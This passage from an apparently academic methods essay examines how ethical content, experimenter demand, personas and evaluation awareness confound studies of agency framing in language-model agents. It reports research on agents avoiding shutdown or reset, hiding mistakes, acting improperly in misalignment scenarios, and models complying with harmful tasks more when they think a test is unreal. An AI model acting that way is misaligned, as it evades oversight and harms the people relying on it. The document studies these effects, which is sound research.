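| | Be flexible about rules if the net benefit is greater | Permission to bend rules |
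| Virtue ethics | Be loyal, reliable and obedient | Good character, duty to obey |
| | Respond to the needs of whoever the agent serves | Duty to serve |

None of the clauses mentions honesty, although several of the improper actions involve falsifying something. Nearly all of the five texts also mix different kinds of content. The utilitarian text permits bending rules, in scenarios where misconduct is largely rule-breaking. The virtue text praises obedience to a party whose interests conflict with the right course of action.

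Wang and colleagues ran the comparison twice. In the main test, the simulated environment warned the agent about improper actions but allowed them, while in an earlier test it blocked them.

| Added text | Misaligned runs, main test | Misaligned runs, earlier test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 79.7% |
| Agent liable | 57.6% | 62.8% |
| User liable | 76.9% | 88.2% |
| Rule-based ethics | 65.6% | 71.9% |
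| Utilitarian ethics | 98.7% | 56.8% |
| Virtue ethics | 92.9% | 69.9% |

The liability results agree in direction. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are more careful when personally liable, but the liability notice also threatened the agent with termination. Half of the scenarios were about an agent trying to avoid being reset or shut down. The threat gives such an agent a reason both to behave well and to hide its mistakes.

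The headline figure also overstates how much the agent's behaviour improved. In the earlier test, the agent-liable notice lowered misaligned runs by 16.9 points, but runs in which the agent used no improper tool rose by only 4.1 points, from 19.6% to 23.7%. Nearly all the remaining difference came from runs in which the agent began something improper but didn't finish it. In one finance scenario with the notice, the agent repeated the same checks until time ran out.

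The utilitarian text had opposite effects in the two tests. Wang and colleagues suggest that weighing costs and benefits gives a reason to follow the rules when the environment blocks violations and an excuse to break them when it doesn't. This is plausible, but the two tests gave different results even where their settings matched. With warnings only and no added text, the rate was 70.3% in the main test and 90.8% in the earlier one. With blocking, it was 64.1% and 79.7%. Something besides the feedback apparently differed between the tests, so the reversal remains unexplained.

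Researchers running a framing study can't assume that an ethical confound pushes results in the expected direction. An experimenter who finds "do what brings the most benefit" inside an agency prompt therefore can't correct for it by subtracting a few points from the result.

### Moral stakes without an order to be moral

Ethical content can change behaviour even when it doesn't look like an instruction. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had nine models play two games in which each player gains by being selfish but both do better by cooperating. Their framework, MoralSim, has a neutral version of each game and three versions with a moral story. In one story, the agent runs an AI company and can train its product on data that respects users' privacy or on data that violates their privacy but wins more customers. The agents had no explicit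 goals.

Cooperation rose with the moral stories in all nine models. The simple average across models went from 16.8% to 41.3%, but the size of the increase varied widely. GPT-4o went from 20.1% to 68.1%, while Qwen-3-235B went from 0% to 7.9%. The models' payoffs fell as cooperation rose, so they were sacrificing some of their own gains to cooperate.

The stories change other things besides the ethics. In the privacy story, for example, watchdogs notice if both companies break the rules, and a story about rival companies may evoke ideas about business as well as morals. The average rise of 24.5 points in these games also can't be subtracted from a 34-point fall in compliance with gray-zone requests, because the tasks have little in common. Backmann and colleagues do establish that moral content can change a model's behaviour substantially without any change in described agency. A study that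 attributes a similar shift to agency has to rule out moral content as the cause.

### An inventory of identity and moral phrases

In *Participation or Observation*, Wyatt (2026) tested both kinds of phrase on the same decision. He asked Qwen 2.5 14B to play one of two arrested accomplices, each of whom can confess or stay silent. Confessing is the better choice for a selfish player. Wyatt built 282 system prompts from short phrases about identity ("You are human"), reality ("This is real life") and morality ("Do what you think is right"), and collected 31,638 responses. With no system prompt, the model confessed 35% of the time.

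| Phrase in the prompt | Subject | Confession rate |
|---|---|---|
| You are human | Identity | 18% |
| You are a person | Identity | 25% |
| This is your choice | Choosing | 32% |
| You are making this choice | Choosing | 64% |
| You must decide | Choosing | 77% |
| What feels right to you | Morality | 26% |
| Do what you think is right | Morality | 3% |
| Consider your values | Morality | 0% |

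Confessions were about as common as with no prompt, or much more common, when the prompt used a phrase about choosing, the closest of the phrases to an agency framing. They were almost absent with two of the three moral phrases. If a prompt said "You are making this choice. Do what you think is right" and confessions fell, this evidence suggests that the second sentence would be the more likely cause.

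The rates don't isolate the effect of each phrase, because Wyatt combined phrases within prompts. "You are human" appears in 133 prompts, "This is real life" in 137 and "This is not a game" in 135. These total 405 appearances in only 282 prompts, so some prompts must contain at least two of the phrases, and each phrase's rate partly reflects the effects of the others. The moral phrase, "Do what you think is right", appears in only nine prompts, too few to explain the low rate for "You are human". Even if all nine contained both phrases, excluding them would raise the rate for "You are human" from 18% to only about 19%, assuming equal numbers of responses per prompt. However, other phrases in those nine prompts could account for much of the moral phrase's 3% rate.

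Wyatt measures each phrase's effect with a log-odds ratio:

$$\text{LOR} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{with}}/(1-p_{\text{with}})}{p_{\text{without}}/(1-p_{\text{without}})}$$

For "You are human" this is −1.5. The confession rate is 18% with the phrase, which implies a rate of about 50% across the conditions without it. The phrase therefore seems to lower confession by about 32 points compared with the other prompts, but by only 17 compared with no prompt. Much of the 32-point difference arises because phrases such as "You must decide" raise confession in the other prompts.

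Wyatt mainly studies whether the model reasons as a participant in the situation or as an outside observer. The participation score averages three parts, one of which compares the number of moral words, such as "fair" and "trust", with the number of strategic words, such as "optimal". A prompt about doing right could therefore also raise this score just by eliciting moral words.

When Wyatt split the responses by two of these parts, the confession rates were as follows.

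| | Strategic reasoning | Moral reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Third person | 60.8% | 5.6% |
| First person | 30.6% | 4.3% |

First-person reasoning was associated with 30 points less confession among the strategic answers but only 1.3 points less among the moral ones. Confession was already rare among the moral answers, so it had little room to fall. The categories come from the model's own explanations, not from experimental assignment, so the moral language may justify a decision to stay silent instead of causing it. An experimenter has to vary agency and ethics separately in the prompt to measure the effect of each.

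### Crossing agency with ethics

The invoice experiment can do this with two slots in the system prompt. The first holds a sentence about agency or a neutral one, and the second holds a sentence about ethics or a neutral one. Every sentence has nine words, so all four prompts are the same length. The alert rates on faulty invoices are invented.

| Condition | Text in the two slots | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|
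| Neither | You run on a server in the main building. The office opens at eight and closes at six. | 20% |
| Agency only | You decide for yourself how to handle each invoice. The office opens at eight and closes at six. | 24% |
| Ethics only | You run on a server in the main building. It is wrong to let other people be cheated. | 38% |
| Both | You decide for yourself how to handle each invoice. It is wrong to let other people be cheated. | 50% |

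The main effect of agency is its average effect with and without the ethics sentence:

$$\frac{(24 - 20) + (50 - 38)}{2} = 8 \text{ points}$$

The main effect of ethics is

$$\frac{(38 - 20) + (50 - 24)}{2} = 22 \text{ points}$$

and the interaction is the difference between the two effects of agency:

$$(50 - 38) - (24 - 20) = 8 \text{ points.}$$

A researcher who tested only the first and last prompts would find a rise of 30 points and might well attribute all of it to agency, though the agency sentence alone adds 4 points and the ethics sentence alone adds 18. Given these results, a developer with room for only one of the two sentences would keep the ethics sentence.

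The interaction can also be negative. Suppose the rates were 20%, 40%, 40% and 42%. The agency sentence would then add 20 points on its own but only 2 when the ethics sentence was also present. One explanation would be that the agency sentence works as an indirect cue to ethics, which adds little when the prompt already mentions ethics. A ceiling effect would produce the same pattern, so the experimenter would want to check that 42% isn't close to the highest alert rate the agent ever reaches.

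The ethics sentence is itself a compound treatment because it combines a judgment that something is wrong, a mention of other people and a hint that cheating may be going on. A fuller design would add conditions for a duty to report and for permission to refuse, especially if the clause-by-clause coding found them in the original framing. Crossing all of these factors would quickly multiply the number of prompts, so it is probably better to run the four prompts above and then test separately whichever clause looks most like a request for the outcome.

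### Taking out the moral words

Sometimes an experimenter has a long agency prompt, written by someone else, with moral language spread throughout, so deleting one sentence won't remove it. Bao and Srikumar (2026), in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, dealt with a similar problem in a study of time perception. They gave 14 models pairs of short stories about events of equal length and asked which event felt longer. In one pair, a character spends the evening either doing household chores or watching a ceiling fan spin. The models mostly answered as human participants did, but more strongly. However, a phrase like "with little to do" might have let the models choose an answer without making any judgement about time.

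Bao and Srikumar had a model rewrite each of 250 hand-edited pairs in two ways. The cue-neutral version removed words that named or evaluated the thing being varied, but kept the characters, the events and their order. The other version was an ordinary paraphrase, which showed how much rewording alone changed the answers. One of the two researchers checked the rewrites and found that 95% preserved the events and their order. Most of the effects remained without the cue words.

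The same procedure works on a framing:

- *Original:* You are a conscientious agent and decide honestly how to treat each invoice.
- *Cue-neutral:* You are an agent and decide how to treat each invoice.
- *Paraphrase:* As a scrupulous agent, you choose in good faith what to do with every invoice.

Suppose the alert rate is 25% without any of these sentences, 40% with the original, 31% with the cue-neutral version and 39% with the paraphrase. Removing the moral words lowers the rate by 9 points and rewording lowers it by 1, so the moral words probably account for about 8 points of the original's 15-point increase.

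This method removes moral vocabulary but can leave moral content in place. A cue-neutral rewrite would barely change "Pensioners go without heating when you let a false invoice through", because the sentence contains no word like "wrong" or "honest". Clause coding should catch such sentences because it is based on meaning.

Bao and Srikumar also checked whether 15 lexical and semantic features of the passages could explain the models' choices, and most effects remained after they controlled for these. In a framing study, the experimenter could score every wording $j$ on features such as its length or its number of moral words, and fit

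$$\ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = \beta_0 + \beta_F F_j + \gamma_1 x_{1j} + \dots + \gamma_k x_{kj}$$

where $p_j$ is the alert rate, $F_j$ is 1 for an agency framing and 0 otherwise, and each $x$ is a feature. The coefficient $\beta_F$ is then the part of the effect that the features don't predict. This needs a lot of wordings. Bao and Srikumar had 6,684 pairs from 115 templates, and they point out that pairs from the same template aren't independent, so the real sample is smaller. With six wordings and 15 features, the equation has no unique solution. Wyatt's 282 prompts would suit this kind of analysis much better, with each phrase as a feature.

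Researchers also have to decide which words count as moral. "Responsible" is a difficult case because, if they count it, the regression may adjust away the effect that a responsibility framing is meant to test.

### Whether responsibility without ethics is still responsibility

The awkward case leads to an objection against this whole approach, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To be responsible for something is to be open to moral praise or blame for it.
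2. A prompt can convey this only by implying that some of the agent's possible actions would be wrong.
3. Text that implies this has ethical content.
4. So a prompt without ethical content can't convey responsibility, and a study that takes out the ethics has removed its own treatment.

The conclusion more or less follows, but the first premise is true of only some of Hart's senses of responsibility. "Your job is to compare each invoice with its order" gives the agent role-responsibility without mentioning right and wrong. "The system records each invoice exactly as you enter it" conveys causal responsibility, also without a moral judgement. Either sentence could fill the first slot of the four-prompt design, with or without the sentence about cheating. Arslan's documentation control was close to this, since it put agents in sole charge of paperwork.

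When a duty tells an agent what it ought to do, the "ought" is often not a moral one, though a defender of the objection might say it always is. If a clerk's job is to sort invoices by date and he sorts them by supplier, he has failed in his duty, but hardly anyone would think he had acted immorally.

The first premise holds for moral responsibility, and the objection is serious. "If a faulty invoice gets through, the blame is yours" does imply that letting one through is bad. But premise 3 conflates telling an agent that it must answer for its conduct with telling it which conduct is wrong, and a prompt can do the first without the second. "You must answer for what you do" leaves the model to judge which conduct is wrong. "You must answer for what you do, and you must report any fraud" adds an ethical instruction, which an experimenter can remove without removing the responsibility.

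A prompt can state a standard of conduct without blaming the agent, but blame implies some standard. Experimenters therefore can't write one of the four cells, moral responsibility with no ethical content, and can't estimate the interaction. But they can still compare the ethics sentence alone with the ethics sentence plus "the blame is yours". If the alert rates are 38% and 44%, assigning the blame adds 6 percentage points for an agent that has already read that cheating is wrong.

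The blame sentence should leave out penalties, unlike the notice that Wang and colleagues used, so that a threat can't explain the extra alerts.

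## When the model guesses what the experiment expects

A responsibility prompt can reveal the result the experimenter hopes for even if it omits penalties and moral instructions, particularly when the agent reads a faulty invoice right after it.

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, described this problem in human participants. He argued that participants treat an experiment partly as a puzzle, try to work out its purpose and then behave in a way that supports the hypothesis. He called all the cues that convey the hypothesis, taken together, the experiment's "demand characteristics". They include campus rumours, the look of the laboratory and the procedure itself. For example, people who take the same test before and after a treatment know that the experimenter expects a change.

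Agreeing to take part in an experiment also makes people remarkably compliant. When an experimenter asked casual acquaintances for a favour and then told them to do five push-ups, they tended to ask "Why?", whereas people who had agreed to take part in a short experiment typically responded to the same request by asking "Where?"

Orne's laboratory then tested whether such cues alone could produce results. It imitated sensory deprivation experiments, in which people spend hours cut off from sights and sounds, but did not deprive participants of either. They sat for four hours in a quiet, well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group had a red panic button, while ten other people had no button and knew that they were controls. The groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures, but only six of these differences were significant, even at the lenient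 10% level.

Cues can also bias responses away from what the experimenter expects. Orne suspected that cues work best when they convey the experiment's purpose without being obvious, and that participants who become fully aware of the experimenter's wishes may overcorrect in trying to be honest.

### Five things a prompt can trigger

Orne attributed compliance to people's respect for science and their wish to be good subjects. An experimenter can explain a language model's compliance without assuming such motives, because its training text includes descriptions of famous experiments and their results, and companies train it further to respond helpfully to requests. But "the model did what the experiment expected" can then mean at least five different things. Each invented sentence below, when added to the invoice checker's prompt, should trigger one of them and as little as possible of the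 others.

| What the model does | Sentence in the prompt | What the sentence leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises a known experiment | Five other checkers have recorded that 40 plus 60 makes 90. | Any label, role or preferred answer |
| Infers the hoped-for answer | Head office predicts that this branch will send more alerts than the others. | Any order or mention of a test |
| Plays an assigned role | Answer as Marta, a clerk who distrusts every supplier. | Any wish on the company's part |
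| Follows an implied instruction | Faulty invoices belong on the supervisor's desk. | Any role or prediction |
| Recognises a test (evaluation awareness) | These invoices are part of a test. | Any hint of what the test measures |

The sentence about the sum copies a classic study by Solomon Asch, in which actors all gave the same obviously wrong answer and about a third of the real participants went along with it.

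An implied instruction would probably produce extra alerts in a real office too, so a company might not mind them. Alerts that depend on the model recognising a test could disappear once the invoices are real. An effect of recognising Asch's experiment would appear only in tasks that resemble it.

### Naming the experiment

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) separated some of these possibilities by repeating classic psychology experiments on language models. Each experiment had a "named" version, whose system prompt stated the effect under study, and a "blind" version, which presented the same task as routine work. The task material was either the familiar textbook material or new material with the same structure. In the conformity task, for example, strings of invented symbols replaced Asch's lines. A model that only remembers the textbook result should show a weaker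 effect on the new material.

The third factor was a persona. Some prompts described the model as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony, others described it as skeptical and comfortable disagreeing, and the rest had no persona. The three factors make 12 conditions, and Bose ran each with 20 random seeds and 8 to 12 items. Most of the experiments used only gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The conformity task also used two Llama models.

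The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120B without a persona. Conformity is the share of answers that followed a unanimous wrong majority. Framing is how much more often the model chose a sure option when the prompt described the outcomes as gains instead of losses. Anchoring is how far an estimate follows a number mentioned beforehand, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Sunk cost is how much more often the model continued a failing project after money had been spent on it.

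| Effect | Familiar, blind | Familiar, named | New, blind | New, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Framing | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Anchoring | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Sunk cost | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

Conformity and framing effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer instead, so it had not misjudged the lines. Anchoring depended on whether the model could already answer the question. For an invented quantity, the model had only the number in the prompt to go on, and Bose accepts that using it may have been reasonable.

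Memory of the textbook can't fully explain the framing result, because the effect was larger on new material. Bose points out that the model may instead have learned how framing experiments generally turn out. The larger Llama model's conformity looks more like memory. When the prompt included the agreeable persona and named the experiment, the model conformed in 46.2% of trials on the familiar task but only 3.8% on the new one.

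The effects of the personas varied. In the named conditions, the disagreeable persona eliminated conformity in all three models, but it reversed the framing effect in gpt-oss-120B, from 0.62 to −0.32 on the familiar material and from 0.79 to −0.46 on the new, so that the model preferred the gamble when the prompt described gains. Even in the blind conditions, the same persona reduced the choice of the sure option from nearly always to about half the time. In an experiment on returning favours, the agreeable persona always granted a demanding request and the disagreeable one almost never did, whether or not the other party had done a favour first, which left the factor under study little room to affect the answer.

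Bose describes these as effects of two prompt sentences, not of personality. The phrase "comfortable disagreeing with others" is close to an instruction not to conform. An agency framing has the same weakness if it describes the model as independent and the experiment measures whether it disagrees with someone. But assigned roles don't change every outcome. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, found that personas such as an occupation significantly changed four models' preferences in economic games but not how consistent their choices were.

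Personas also changed how often the model refused to answer. When Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between members of two groups, it refused 23.8% of the time in the familiar, named condition without a persona, but only about 2% of the time with either persona. Comparing only the completed answers would therefore be misleading, because refusals removed more answers from one condition than from the others. Bose nearly missed this because the software searched for refusals with straight apostrophes, while the model's had curly ones, so they were first counted as unreadable output. A framing study should count refusals separately in each condition, since calling the model an agent may also change how often it refuses.

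It is less clear how much this tells us about unlabelled agency framings. The named prompt told the model that it was a participant in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. This gave the model a label, a role and a known result, and revealed that it was being tested. The word "conformity" also nearly gave away the expected answer. Bose has not yet run the most useful control, which would attach the wrong label to a task and test whether the model follows the label or the task. Apart from those on conformity, the results come from one model, and the framing experiment used only one scenario for each kind of material. The blind conditions are somewhat reassuring, because even the familiar line task produced no conformity without the label.

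### A prompt that took the defect for granted

Prompts can also suggest an answer by accident. The early prompt in Arslan's supply-chain study did this by asserting that there was a defect. The auditor, the separate model that read the agents' reports, went along with the assertion in most of the clean runs without an alarm. Arslan regards this as compliance with a false premise, not as evidence that the auditor invents defects. In terms of the five possibilities, the auditor followed an implied instruction, because asking where the defect entered implies that the auditor should name a location.

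For the GPT-4.1 Mini agents, a prompt asserting that there was a defect made the auditor less accurate even when the assertion was true. In runs that did contain a defect, the auditor named the right link 26.0% of the time under that prompt and 38.2% under a neutral one. For the Claude Haiku agents, accuracy did not change.

The neutral prompt also contained a cue. It stated that reporting no defect was correct if there was none, which may partly explain why the auditor made no allegations in clean runs without an alarm. The statement didn't stop the auditor from alleging defects altogether, since it still did so in about 40% of the runs that had one.

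Responsibility framings can easily contain the same kind of premise. "You are responsible for catching the faults in these invoices" implies that there are faults, while "You are responsible for checking these invoices" assigns nearly the same duty without implying any.

### Putting bounds on demand

An experimenter can't remove every cue, but can measure how much an explicit one changes behaviour. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) proposes telling some participants that the experimenter expects more of a behaviour and others that the experimenter expects less. If these statements are stronger than any hint already in the experiment, the behaviour that would occur without any hint lies between the two results.

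Let $a(A)$ be the alert rate that prompt A would produce if the agent ignored the experimenter's wishes. Let $a^+(A)$ be the rate when the prompt also states that the experimenter expects more alerts, and $a^-(A)$ the rate when it states that the experimenter expects fewer. With the same notation for prompt B, the bounds on the effect of switching from A to B are

$$a^-(B) - a^+(A) \;\le\; a(B) - a(A) \;\le\; a^+(B) - a^-(A).$$

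For the invoice checker, the added sentence could be "We expect agents with these instructions to send more alerts than they normally would", or the same with "fewer". de Quidt and colleagues chose similar wording to avoid deceiving anyone. Since the instructions include the sentence itself, the experimenter really does expect more from one group and less from the other. Here are some invented alert rates:

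| | Fewer expected | No statement | More expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 22% | 24% | 27% |
| Prompt B | 33% | 36% | 41% |

The ordinary comparison gives an effect of 12 points. The lower bound is 33 − 27 = 6 points and the upper bound is 41 − 22 = 19. Even if hidden demand lowered the alert rate under A and raised it under B as strongly as these sentences do, B would still raise the alert rate.

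The experimenter can also compare the prompts when both state the same expectation. The shared statement should reduce any difference in what the agent guesses, though it removes that difference completely only if the agent treats the statement as certain. The effect is 14 points when the stated expectation is more alerts and 11 when it is fewer.

In human participants, the bounds were usually narrow. Across 11 standard tasks, such as splitting money or making a risky investment, the gap between the "more" and "less" groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations. A stronger wording, which told people they would "do us a favor" by giving or investing more (or less), widened the gap to about 0.6. In one task, people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, either unpaid or for one cent per 100 points. The bounds on the effect of pay ran from 0.67 to 0.75 standard deviations with the weaker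 wording and from 0.23 to 1.21 with the stronger one, so pay increased effort under both.

The method assumes that participants don't defy the stated expectation too often, that the statement is stronger than the cues already present, and that it doesn't change behaviour in any other way. The last assumption is doubtful for an agent. "We expect you to give more" is a hint to a person dividing ten dollars, but in a system prompt it reads much like an order. An order in the expected direction only widens the bounds. The bounds fail if both statements shift behaviour in the same direction, for instance because both reveal that an experiment is going on. If prompt B gives an alert rate of 36% without a statement, 45% with a statement that fewer alerts are expected and 50% with a statement that more are expected, the range from 45% to 50% may not contain the rate the experimenter wants to know.

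Defiance could be a problem too. When de Quidt and colleagues tested the same people before and after a strong statement, about 65% changed in the requested direction, 30% didn't change and only 5% did the opposite, so the backlash Orne suspected was rare. But a prompt that calls a model independent might produce more of it, as Bose's disagreeable persona did when it reversed the framing effect. The experimenter should therefore always include the condition without a statement and check that its rate lies between the other two. Passing this check doesn't prove the bounds are right, because nobody can observe behaviour free of demand.

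### Whether the small effects in people transfer

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, give another reason to think the problem is small, at least in people. They repeated five survey experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a random subset what the researchers hoped to find. They report that this information did not change the treatment effects. Even paying people to respond as the researchers expected did not produce consistent demand effects.

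The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) contrasts this result with Sood's argument that participants in online surveys aren't attentive enough to adjust their answers. This possible explanation would not apply to language models, because a model processes every word of a short prompt and so can't miss a stated hypothesis the way a bored respondent can. Inattention may not fully explain the result even for people, since de Quidt and colleagues cite evidence that online workers follow instructions more attentively than college students do.

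Bose's results suggest that the human finding doesn't transfer reliably. Naming the experiment raised gpt-oss-120B's conformity from zero to 83.3%, while both Llama models stayed below 1% without a persona. The comparison with Mummolo and Peterson is loose, because Bose named a famous effect and they stated a hypothesis about a survey. But the label had a large effect on one model and almost none on the other two, so an average from human studies is a poor guide. Experimenters should measure how the model they are studying responds to stated expectations.

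### What the other remedies leave open

The review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* concludes that good design is usually enough and that bounds work well when doubts remain. Several of the usual design precautions partly carry over to language models.

A person who sees both versions of a question can easily guess what the study compares. Running each prompt in a new session prevents this with a model, because it never sees the two versions together. The model could still infer the purpose from a single prompt that reveals it, or from what it learned about experiments in training.

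A cover task can make an experiment's real question less obvious. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) tested whether a warning about AI detection software changes how people write with a chatbot. He invited the 21 writers to a study of how people use AI writing tools, which was true but broader than his real question, and analysed the texts they would have produced anyway. For an agent, the experimenter could mix invoices with filing and currency conversions, so that faulty invoices are only a small part of the work. The sentence about responsibility would still stand out if nothing else in the prompt resembled it. A false cover story would also break the rule against deception that Wang and colleagues take from experimental economics, where minimising demand is also a basic principle.

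At the end of the study, Tabach asked the writers what they thought it was about, and nobody guessed correctly. Orne was wary of this method because neither the experimenter nor the participant wants to discover that the participant has to be excluded. He also noted that people may work out the hypothesis afterwards from their own behaviour. He preferred to show the full procedure to a separate group who didn't take part in it, then ask them what the experimenter was trying to prove and how they would have behaved.

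This method is easy to copy with a model. In a new session, the experimenter shows it the complete prompt and a faulty invoice as quoted text and asks what result somebody might be hoping for. If 70% of the answers under prompt B and 65% under prompt A mention reporting the fault, guessing is unlikely to explain a large difference in alerts. It might if the figures are 70% and 10%. But a model that can name the hypothesis when asked may not use it when checking invoices. A model can also act on a hypothesis it doesn't name, since Ren and colleagues found that models' choices can depend on information that their stated beliefs don't reflect.

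*Realistic settings.* Real-looking invoices and working tools make a test harder to recognise, which matters because recognising a test can change a model's behaviour in either direction. According to the research that Bose reviews, reasoning models refuse more when they think a prompt is an audit and comply more when they think it is hypothetical, carrying out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognise the situation as unreal. An invoice checker that suspects a test might therefore send more alerts because someone is watching, or fewer because nobody will lose money.

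Realism doesn't remove the problem if prompt B makes the situation look like a test. The experimenter can ask a model in separate sessions how likely each prompt is to come from a test, and compare the answers for A and B. A more direct check is to add "These invoices are part of a test" to both prompts in half of the runs. If B adds 12 points without that line and 30 with it, evaluation awareness probably contributes to the effect. If B adds about 12 points either way, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised the test even without the added line.

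### When the treatment is also the cue

In a drug trial, a placebo pill can keep the doctor's hints and leave out the chemical, because the two reach the patient separately. Orne could likewise keep the panic button and leave out the sensory deprivation. In a framing study, the sentence about responsibility is both the treatment and the hint, so no placebo prompt can remove what "you must answer for your decisions" states and still keep everything it suggests.

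Whether the model's response to perceived wishes is a confound depends partly on whose wishes they are. De Quidt and colleagues point out that an experimenter sometimes stands in for a real authority, such as an employer, and that the response to the employer's perceived wishes may then be part of the effect under study. If the agent concludes from prompt B that the company wants careful checking, it could conclude the same in the company's real office. This is arguably how telling an employee that he is responsible normally works. But if the agent concludes that a researcher wants to show that responsibility framings work, its extra alerts are a product of the experiment.

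Reducing the signs of research in the prompt should reduce the extra alerts if the model raises them because it thinks a researcher wants them, but not if it raises them because it thinks the company does. The experimenter can also measure something that the model is unlikely to connect with the hypothesis, such as how many lines of the order the agent opens before it records a sound invoice. A model that guesses that somebody wants it to look careful might open more lines too, so this measure makes the guess a less plausible explanation but doesn't rule it out.

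An experimenter can test for a response to demand by changing the signs of an experiment, keeping the stated duty the same, and checking whether the alerts change. The result may differ from one model to another, as it did with the Asch label. If "demand" instead covered all of a language model's behaviour, on the grounds that the model always follows cues in the text, the term could not distinguish one kind of behaviour from another.

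### Beliefs that come from training

Another way to keep the cue out of the prompt is to train the model. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, did this with beliefs about the self. They trained separate versions of ten open-weight models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each version learned reactions written from the perspective of someone who held one of six beliefs, including that they were incapable and that they were capable. The events and the system prompt were the same for all six beliefs, and words that named the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies.

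On a questionnaire written by clinicians, with kinds of question that the training had not covered, the trained models chose answers that expressed their belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often. Their behaviour also changed. On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained on "incapable" reactions chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained on "capable" ones. Both versions received the same prompt during the test, so this difference could not have come from the prompt's wording.

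Wu and colleagues also gave untrained models the same beliefs by describing a persona in the prompt. These models' questionnaire answers shifted too, but the prompt seems to have worked differently from training. When they controlled for how closely each answer resembled the text that had conveyed the belief, the effect of the persona description fell from 0.28 to 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.15), while the effect of training remained in nine of the ten models. The prompted models may therefore have been choosing answers that sounded like their prompt, which is a simple way of giving the experimenter the answers the prompt suggests.

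Prompted beliefs must do more than that, because prompting also reproduced the effects on behaviour in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. The similarity analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that any framing study that uses written answers could usefully measure how far those answers merely resemble the framing.

Role-play can also confound training experiments. The training prompt told the model that it was an ordinary person talking with a counsellor, so the model might have learned to play a character in that setting. With no system prompt or an ordinary assistant prompt, the shift in questionnaire answers was still 44% to 88% as large, so it didn't depend entirely on the role.

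For the invoice checker, an experimenter could train one version on reactions from someone who treats outcomes as their own responsibility and another on reactions from someone who leaves them to others, with no invoices or alerts in either set. Both versions would check the same invoices under the same neutral prompt. The training text would need the same checks for length, emphasis and moral content as a prompt. The experimenter would also need a version trained on neutral text, because training on even emotionally neutral replies made three of Wu and colleagues' models choose "worthy" answers 14 to 24 points more often. Their study did not test beliefs about agency or responsibility.

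## Questionnaire answers and behaviour in agentic tasks

Wu and colleagues measured both questionnaire answers and behaviour in their trained models, and both changed. An experimenter who uses only a questionnaire has to assume that behaviour changes with the answers. This assumption often fails for language models, and it is especially risky in a framing study because the model can take its answers from the framing itself.

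### Four kinds of outcome

An experimenter with one faulty invoice can collect four kinds of data from the invoice checker:

| Outcome | What the experimenter does |
|---|---|
| Self-description | Asks how far the agent agrees with "I feel responsible for the invoices I record" |
| Recommendation | Shows the invoice and asks whether a clerk who received it should alert her supervisor |
| Prediction | Shows the invoice and asks whether the agent would alert the supervisor |
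| Action | Gives the agent the invoice, the order and a tool that sends alerts |

People's answers also don't always match their actions. Someone may describe himself as careful, advise colleagues to check every total and expect to check them himself, then skip the checks on a Friday afternoon.

Questionnaire answers and tool calls are both text that a language model produces, but the distinction matters when somebody measures one and draws conclusions about the other. A company that wants more alerts needs to know whether the agent sends them. A company whose product only gives advice could reasonably treat recommendations as the behaviour it cares about.

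### An item that repeats the framing

Prompt B contains the sentence "You are responsible for your decisions and for the people they affect." If a questionnaire then asks whether the agent feels responsible for its decisions, the agent can answer by matching the question to that sentence. Suppose its agreement averages 3.1 out of 7 under prompt A and 6.4 under prompt B. This difference is a successful manipulation check because it shows that the model processed the framing, but it is very weak evidence of whether the agent will treat invoices differently.

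An experimenter could include a nonsense trait to estimate how much of the model's agreement comes only from repeating the prompt. For example, if the prompt describes the model as "a Tuesday agent", the model will probably agree that it is one, though nobody would expect this to affect its alerts.

The questionnaire can also include items that vary in how closely they match the framing. "Mistakes in this work are mine to answer for" closely paraphrases prompt B, while "I compare every line of an invoice with the order" describes conduct the prompt doesn't mention. If the framing raises agreement with the first item but not the second, the model is probably restating its prompt, as Wu and colleagues' prompted models may have done.

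### A persona that changed the answers

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared questionnaire answers with behaviour in 12 instruction-tuned models. The questionnaires covered self-regulation and the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The behavioural tests included a card game about risk, a measure of social bias and a test of sycophancy, which measured whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma when it saw the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion.

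Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people would predict, where guessing would give 50%. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of associations ran in the expected direction.

In the part of their work closest to a framing study, Han and colleagues added a description of an agreeable persona to the prompt. They then used a regression to predict from a model's scores whether it had received the persona. The coefficient for self-reported agreeableness was 3.95, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of the persona by about 52. The coefficient for sycophancy, the behavioural measure, was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by 1.03 and was not statistically significant.

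These coefficients measure how well each score predicts the persona, not how much the persona changes each score. They also come from different regressions, one with six traits and the other with a single behavioural measure. The result varied with how Han and colleagues wrote the persona. Across three styles of prompt, the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 and was statistically significant in at least one. The persona therefore had little or inconsistent effect on behaviour, but these results do not show that it had none.

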